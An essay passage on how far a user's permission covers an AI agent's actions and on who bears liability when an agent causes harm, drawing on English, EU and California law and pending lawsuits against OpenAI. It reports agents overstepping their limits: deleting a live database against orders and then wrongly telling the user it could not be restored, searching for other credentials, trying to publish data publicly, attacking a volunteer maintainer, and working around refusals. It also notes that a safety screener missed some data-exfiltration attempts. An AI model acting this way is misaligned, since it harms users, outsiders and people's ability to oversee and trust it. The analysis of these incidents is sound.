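### Three tests of what a permission covers

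Suppose a user tells an agent to fix a bug in a shop's checkout page, turns off approvals and goes to lunch. Three tests can help decide whether her permission covers what the agent does next.

Whether a broad permission covers an agent's action depends partly on what the user said, and the agent can get her to say more before it starts. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The model replies with the dates, a three-night stay near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and asks whether that sounds right. OpenAI also required every such permission to expire, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new one.

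But nobody lists every file an agent may touch, so a test that counted only the user's explicit words would make agents useless. American agency law, which governs people who act for others, also allows whatever is necessary or incidental to the task. But it can be hard to tell what counts as incidental. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its screener let through, and in most cases the screener had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, or treated one earlier approval of something similar as approval of the new action.

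Agents should read refusals broadly for the same reason. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If the developer won't let the agent delete a folder, the agent shouldn't empty the folder file by file. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 Model Spec now bars OpenAI's models from getting around a prohibition indirectly or by delegating the job.

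Another test is what the user could have foreseen. Any developer knows that an agent may break the build or delete the wrong file, but foreseeing this isn't the same as permitting it. A woman who lends her car to a careless brother can foresee a speeding ticket, but she hasn't told him he may speed. Giving foreseeability too much weight would also mean that the worse agents behaved, the more their users would have "agreed" to, because every published accident makes the next one easier to foresee.

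The remaining test is whether the user would have refused the command if asked. It rules out commands that her words technically allow but that she would never have wanted. The test has to use what someone could have known beforehand, because everyone would refuse a command after seeing it cause a disaster. Taken literally, it would also rule out far too little, because most of Anthropic's testers said yes when they were asked. The test therefore has to be whether a user who is paying attention and knows what the command will do would refuse it.

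An agent can treat a predicted refusal as a reason to check with the user, even though predicted agreement does not count as permission. If it wrongly predicts that she would refuse, it only asks her one unnecessary question, whereas acting on a wrong prediction that she would agree means doing something she never allowed.

| What the agent does while fixing the bug | Did she say so? | Could she foresee it? | Would she have refused? |
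|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites part of the checkout code | In effect, yes | Yes | No |
| Deletes old log files to free up space | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Uses an administrator's password that it found in another folder | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Posts an error report containing customers' names on a public site | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The last two rows resemble incidents at Anthropic. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the screener blocked the attempt.

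Her permission covers an act if her words include it or the task plainly requires it, and she wouldn't have refused it. It covers the rewrite and arguably deleting the log files, but not the last two acts. What she could foresee matters separately, because it shows which mistakes she accepted the risk of. If the agent deletes a log file she needed, she may not have authorized that, but she can't complain that the agent didn't ask her first.

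### A deleted database and an attack on a volunteer

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. He had told it, sometimes in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

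Lemkin's instruction to change nothing shows that he did not authorize the deletion. It is harder to say whether he accepted the risk of it. Anyone who gives an agent access to a live database takes the risk that it will misread an instruction. But a customer who types "change nothing" would reasonably assume that the product can enforce that instruction, and Replit was in a much better position to know that it couldn't.

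In the other case, the agent harmed an outsider. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026, he turned down code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent published a blog post attacking him for it. The agent's anonymous owner later said that they hadn't told it to do so. That matters for how much to blame the owner, but Shambaugh would have had the same complaint even if the owner had allowed the agent to publish anything at all.

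### Side effects as a default that users can override

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instructed the model to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, even within a scope the user had agreed to. Side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. The model should also avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad outcomes that the user might not have intended to allow. If a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead, so that she could get them back. Before an irreversible step, it should make a backup or try a dry run. The rule was root-level, so no user could switch it off.

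In October 2026, OpenAI moved the rule to user level, so users can now override it. A follower of Mill would approve of a user overriding it for her own property, for example by saying of her emails, "just delete them, I don't want an archive."

Mowshowitz writes that the change makes him sad. He adds that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. This is partly right, because a user could always agree to a scope that listed expensive or irreversible side effects as acceptable. But under the old rule, an agent with permission to delete anything still had to pick the gentler of two methods when either would do the job, and the user can now waive that requirement.

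The old rule also told the model to avoid disrupting non-users, and no user can waive that on their behalf. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user on a shared computing cluster said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which may have belonged to a colleague. Other root-level rules protect people's private information and forbid breaking the law, but they wouldn't obviously protect the colleague's work. OpenAI would have done better to split the rule, letting users override the part that protects their own things and leaving the rest at root level.

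Only an explicit instruction overrides a user-level rule, and turning off approvals isn't one. A developer who turns them off has said she doesn't want to answer questions, but she hasn't mentioned backups, so the agent should still make them. Mowshowitz also quotes a related rule that OpenAI kept at root level. It requires the model to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation.

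### The shop's customer records

Damage to the developer's machine is the easy part of her case. If the agent wrecks her setup and she spends a day reinstalling everything, she accepted that risk when she turned off approvals. If her employer owns the machine, she can accept the risk only as far as the employer allows, because the loss would be the employer's.

She can't, however, waive the customers' claims over their records. The agent needn't wrong them just by reading an address, since they gave their details so that their orders would arrive, and they presumably expect the shop to use software to handle them. But the shop and anyone who works with their data there owe them reasonable care. Whether she may run the agent where it can reach their records therefore depends on how much risk this creates for them and how easily she could avoid it.

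Suppose, as in the opening section, that an agent working without approvals does serious damage in one task out of a thousand, and that one in fifty of those accidents exposes the customer table. Over 500 tasks, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent. If the shop has 80,000 customers, the expected number of people exposed is about 800. The developer could avoid nearly all of this risk by taking an afternoon to replace the real table with made-up customers, which would work just as well for finding most bugs. Leaving the real table there is careless even if nothing leaks.

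If she is like Anthropic's testers, by late afternoon she would be stopping only about one dangerous command in twenty, so turning the approvals back on would barely protect the customers. A *sandbox* protects them better. It is a closed-off environment in which the agent's commands can't reach the customer table or the internet, however the agent behaves. It also interrupts her less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut the number of prompts by 84 percent. But a sandbox works only if someone sets it up correctly, and many tasks need the internet, which tempts people to open the sandbox up again.

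When the agent works in the sandbox and the customers in the table are invented, the user can consent to commands that nobody has specified, because the worst of them would mostly hurt her or an employer who has agreed. Most soft paternalists should accept this too, since she can understand the worst case without predicting the commands.

The provider has duties before the real table leaks, separate from the question of who pays if it does. Anthropic designed its screener never to approve sending secrets or private code to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do that is supposed to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The screener still misses some attempts, and in an earlier test by Anthropic it let through 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. But while auto mode is on, it gives the customers some protection that doesn't depend on the user's attention.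 With the checks off, the provider can't see whose data is on the machine, so before removing them it can ask her once whether the agent will be able to reach other people's records. She knows the answer to that even if she has no idea how often agents fail. If she says yes, the provider should insist on a sandbox that keeps the records out of reach.

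## What accepting a risk changes in a claim for damages

Suppose the developer agreed to let the agent run without approvals but never set up a sandbox, and the agent wipes the shop's live order database. The third disagreement among the four views is whether, given her agreement, the shop or the company that made the agent bears the loss.

Followers of Mill and Feinberg will tend to side with the shop, because someone who accepts a risk but makes somebody else pay for the loss hasn't really accepted it. Soft paternalists will ask how much she knew about the odds. People who think some harms lie beyond consent may let her give up a claim for damage to a database, but they won't let anyone give up compensation for serious bodily injury. Those who read consent narrowly will say that she may have agreed to run the risk without agreeing not to sue over it. English judges have mostly taken this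 last view.

### How volenti works in court

Anyone who sues for negligence in England must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, broke it, and so caused her loss. Even if she shows all of that, she gets nothing if the defence of *volenti* succeeds, so judges are strict about it. The defendant has to show that she was capable of making the decision, had full knowledge of the risk, accepted it freely, and agreed to give up her claim if the harm occurred. She can agree through her conduct alone.

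In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a railway contractor's employee was drilling rock under a crane that swung stones over his head without warning. He knew it was dangerous and kept working until a stone fell on him. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages, because a man who stays in a dangerous job hasn't, just by staying, agreed to bear the results of his employer's negligence. An employee whose manager wants everyone to give the new AI assistant access to their email is in a similar position.

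*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) shows how much the fourth element requires. Mr. Nettleship agreed to teach a friend's wife to drive after checking that her insurance covered passengers. On the third lesson she hit a lamp post, and the crash broke his kneecap. He obviously knew that learners crash. Lord Denning held that neither knowing about a risk nor being willing to take it is enough to defeat a claim: "Nothing will suffice short of an agreement to waive any claim for negligence." Nettleship's question about the insurance showed that he meant to keep his claim.

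The defense does sometimes succeed. In *ICI v Shatwell* (1964), two brothers who set off explosives at a quarry tested a circuit of detonators in the open, which their employer had forbidden, because their cable was too short to reach the shelter and they didn't want to wait for a longer one. George Shatwell was injured and sued the company, arguing that it was liable for his brother's share of the fault. He lost because he had known exactly what the danger was and nobody had pressured him to take the risk. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), Morris and Murray spent an afternoon drinking, and Murray, who had drunk the equivalent of 17 whiskies, offered to take Morris up in his light aircraft. Morris drove them to the airfield and helped get the plane ready. It crashed, killing Murray, and Morris recovered nothing from Murray's estate.

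Shatwell and Morris each helped create a specific danger shortly before it hurt them, and each could see it as well as the other man could. A developer who turns off approvals in March and loses a database in September is less able to judge the risk. She knows that agents make mistakes, but the provider knows how often and in which situations they make them, and which faults it hasn't fixed yet. *Shatwell* is also little help to a provider whose own carelessness caused the loss, because ICI had done nothing wrong itself.

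Even a clear-headed choice can fail as a defense when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), officers knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but failed to take proper precautions, and he killed himself. The House of Lords rejected the defense that he had consented to the harm (volenti), even assuming he was of sound mind, though it halved the damages. Police have unusual control over a prisoner, and courts haven't settled what a chatbot's provider owes a suicidal adult. But a provider that has undertaken to watch for such users could hardly argue that a user's wish to die releases it from liability.

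Courts more often respect an adult's choice by finding that the defendant wasn't careless. In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), an 18-year-old broke his neck diving into a shallow lake, and the House of Lords held that the council didn't have to protect him from an obvious risk he had chosen to run. An honest opt-in mainly helps a provider show that it took reasonable care. If the fasting man faints on day eight, as the chatbot told him he might, the provider can say that it took reasonable care, and then volenti doesn't arise. If he collapses because the chatbot gave him the wrong salt dose, his opt-in doesn't give the provider the defense it would then need.

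### Sharing the loss

Until 1945, English claimants who were partly to blame for their own injuries usually got nothing. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act of that year lets judges reduce the damages instead, by whatever share they think just, so they have much less reason to use volenti against a claimant they think was foolish. Nettleship lost half his damages because he had shared control of the car.

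Seat belt cases may be the best precedent for a user who switches off a safeguard. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), Lord Denning suggested reducing an unbelted claimant's damages by 25 percent if a belt would have prevented the injury, by 15 percent if it would have made the injury a good deal less severe, and not at all if it would have made no difference. By the same reasoning, a provider that blames a user for turning off approvals should have to show that approvals would have helped. Anthropic could find that hard to show, because its own testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

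### What written terms cannot do

A provider that can't rely on volenti might turn to its terms of service, but English law limits the liability they can exclude. Under section 2 of the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses only if it proves that the term is reasonable. Agreeing to such a term, or knowing about it, doesn't by itself count as voluntarily accepting a risk.

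Section 2 now covers contracts between businesses, such as the shop's contract for its coding agent. Section 65 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* covers the companion user and the fasting man, and has the same ban on excluding liability for death and injury. It defines injury to include "any impairment of physical or mental condition". It also has a similar rule about acceptance, so a ticked box marked "I accept all risks" is very weak evidence that the user accepted a risk, even if they read it. A provider could still rely on better evidence, such as a conversation in which the user asked about a particular danger, understood the answer and went ahead.

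Judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, ask whether a release affects the public interest. In *Tunkl v Regents* (1963), a patient had to sign away his right to sue for negligence before a university hospital would admit him. The state's supreme court struck the release down and listed six signs of an invalid release, not all of which need to be present. The ratings of the two AI products below are rough because they don't come from a court.

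| Sign that a release is invalid | Chatbot used for health questions | Explicit companion |
|---|---|---|
| The business is a suitable one to regulate | Yes | Yes |
| The public badly needs the service | For some people | No |
| The company offers it to anyone who qualifies | Yes | Yes, if adult |
| The company has far more bargaining power | Yes | Less clearly, since she can do without it |
| The terms are standard, with no option to pay more for protection | Usually | Usually |
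| The customer is under the company's control and exposed to its carelessness | Partly | Partly |

California courts have often upheld releases for nonessential activities such as gyms and parachuting, so the companion's maker has a better chance of enforcing one than the health chatbot's maker. But a release generally doesn't cover gross negligence, and a manufacturer can't use one to escape *strict liability*, which makes it pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. How much a release protects the maker therefore depends heavily on whether a chatbot is a product.

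### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and doesn't require people harmed by a defect in it to prove carelessness. The new rules apply to products put on the market after December 8, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Courts may have to decide which rules cover a chatbot that went on sale in 2023 and has run on a new model every few months since.

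No contract can limit this liability toward the injured person. A court may reduce the damages, even to nothing, if the user's own fault contributed to the harm. It is less clear whether knowingly accepting a risk counts as fault, so it is uncertain how far the defence of volenti, which bars claims by people who accepted the risk, still applies.

The European Union adds in the directive's preamble that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior. Manufacturers must also allow for some foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A developer approving her eightieth command of the day may well have a similar lapse.

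The directive has large gaps, though. It doesn't treat information as a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's top court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could make the same argument about the wrong salt dose. The fasting man would answer that the chatbot produced the error itself, in reply to his own details, so the fault was in the software. On a careful reading of the text, his answer seems better than the newspaper analogy, but no court has ruled on it.

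The directive also leaves out data used for professional purposes, privacy violations and purely financial losses. It would therefore not cover the shop's database, the customers whose addresses leaked, or the retired man whose agent sent his savings to the wrong account. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped some of them, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the proposal.

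### What AI companies have argued

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They also blame OpenAI for releasing the model despite concerns about its flattery. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company argued Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's filing, which attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT."

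Misuse is a different defense from volenti. OpenAI argues that Adam used the product in a way the company had forbidden. Volenti would require him to have accepted the risk and given up his claim, which is very hard to say of a suicidal 16-year-old. An opt-in would weaken the misuse defense, because turning on a setting the provider offers is an intended use of the product, unlike getting around a filter, which may be misuse.

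Most of the rulings so far are about procedure. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This means the cases will be handled together, but it doesn't decide who is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people who died in five of the cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a solution that relies on age checks would miss the three who were adults.

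In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida treated a companion chatbot as a product for claims about its design features (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether the design was defective.

Two lawsuits over one set of conversations show where acceptance of risk could matter. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. A state case concerns her death, and a federal case concerns his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused to halt the federal case in April 2026 but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI could at least try to argue that Soelberg accepted a risk by using ChatGPT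 as he did, but it can't argue that about his mother. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that when a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

Newer complaints are more like the fasting example. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If these allegations are true, a court will have to distinguish the risk of changing one's own treatment from the risk of getting a bad plan for it.

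In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A user's opt-in can't end those cases, because the states are enforcing their own laws.

### An adult mode and a wiped database

Suppose the woman with the companion lives in England, becomes clinically depressed after a year of explicit role-play, and sues. The provider can't rely on its terms to exclude liability for negligently causing her illness. But if it warned her of the risk of attachment and behaved decently, she will struggle to show that it was careless. If the companion made her feel guilty whenever she tried to log off, she has a better case, and volenti should fail because she never agreed to that. She would still have to prove that the companion caused her depression, which would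 be difficult. Under the EU directive, a court could presume the causal link if proving it were excessively difficult and she showed that it was likely.

Suppose that wiping the order database cost the shop £40,000, and that a nightly backup would have limited the loss to £10,000. The provider had advised customers to keep backups and to run the agent without checks only in isolated environments. It had also known for three weeks that the agent's "dry run" option sometimes executed commands for real, and told nobody. The developer used that option, and the agent wiped the database.

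The shop didn't accept the risk of a fault that the provider was hiding, so the defence of volenti (consent to the risk) fails. But the developer was careless too, so a judge might take 20 percent off the first £10,000 because she ran the agent on a live machine, and 50 percent off the other £30,000 because she also had no backup. The provider would then pay £8,000 plus £15,000, or £23,000. In practice a judge would probably choose one round percentage for the whole loss. Turning off the approvals adds little to her share, since she might well have approved a command labeled as a dry run.

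| What happened | Provider pays | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made an ordinary mistake of the kind the provider had warned about, and the provider had been careful | £0 | £40,000 |
| The provider hid the fault | £23,000 | £17,000 |
| The provider hid the fault, but a contract term validly caps its liability at a year's fees of £2,400 | £2,400 | £37,600 |
| The provider told her about the fault, and she knowingly used the option on live data anyway | Probably £0 | £40,000 |

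The liability cap affects the damages more than anything the developer did. To rely on the cap, the provider must show that it was reasonable, and the court will consider the provider's resources and whether it could have insured itself. Judges often uphold caps that companies negotiated with each other, but a small shop that clicked through standard terms has a better chance of getting one set aside.

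### Is it paternalistic to keep the right to sue?

A follower of Feinberg can object to all of these limits. If an adult may risk her health, she should also be allowed to give up her right to sue in return for a cheaper subscription. The right is hers, and a law that won't let her trade it seems to treat her as unable to look after her own interests.

But such a law only makes her promise not to sue unenforceable. She can still use the product and take the risk, much as a man whose slavery contract is void can go on serving his master. After an injury, she can still settle, or decide that it was her own fault and not sue.

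Waiving claims also affects how careful the provider is. Suppose a provider's carelessness costs the average user £50 a year, and spending £5 per user would cut this to £20. Users can't see the improvement. If they have all waived their claims, a provider that makes it has higher costs and a product that looks the same, so it may not bother. If the provider has to pay for the harm, it will make the improvement and can cover its costs by raising the price by £25. The average user then pays £25 more and avoids a £50 loss. Someone can favor making the provider pay without thinking users are poor judges of their own good, because the problem is that users can't inspect what they are buying.

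A careful user who keeps backups, and whose own expected loss was only £10, is however £15 worse off. She might reasonably want a cheaper version without the right to sue. One way to offer it, based on *Tunkl*'s fifth sign, is to let customers choose between a higher price with protection and a lower price without it. That seems fair for a business insuring its own database.

Liability can also remove the choice it was supposed to leave open, because a provider that fears large verdicts may drop a setting that most of its users handle well. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American makers of childhood vaccines out of the market, and in 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund to keep the rest in it. The possible loss of such settings is a good reason not to make providers pay for every bad result of a risk they disclosed honestly. It's a much weaker reason to excuse them from paying for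 a fault they knew about and hid, since they can avoid that liability by telling their users.
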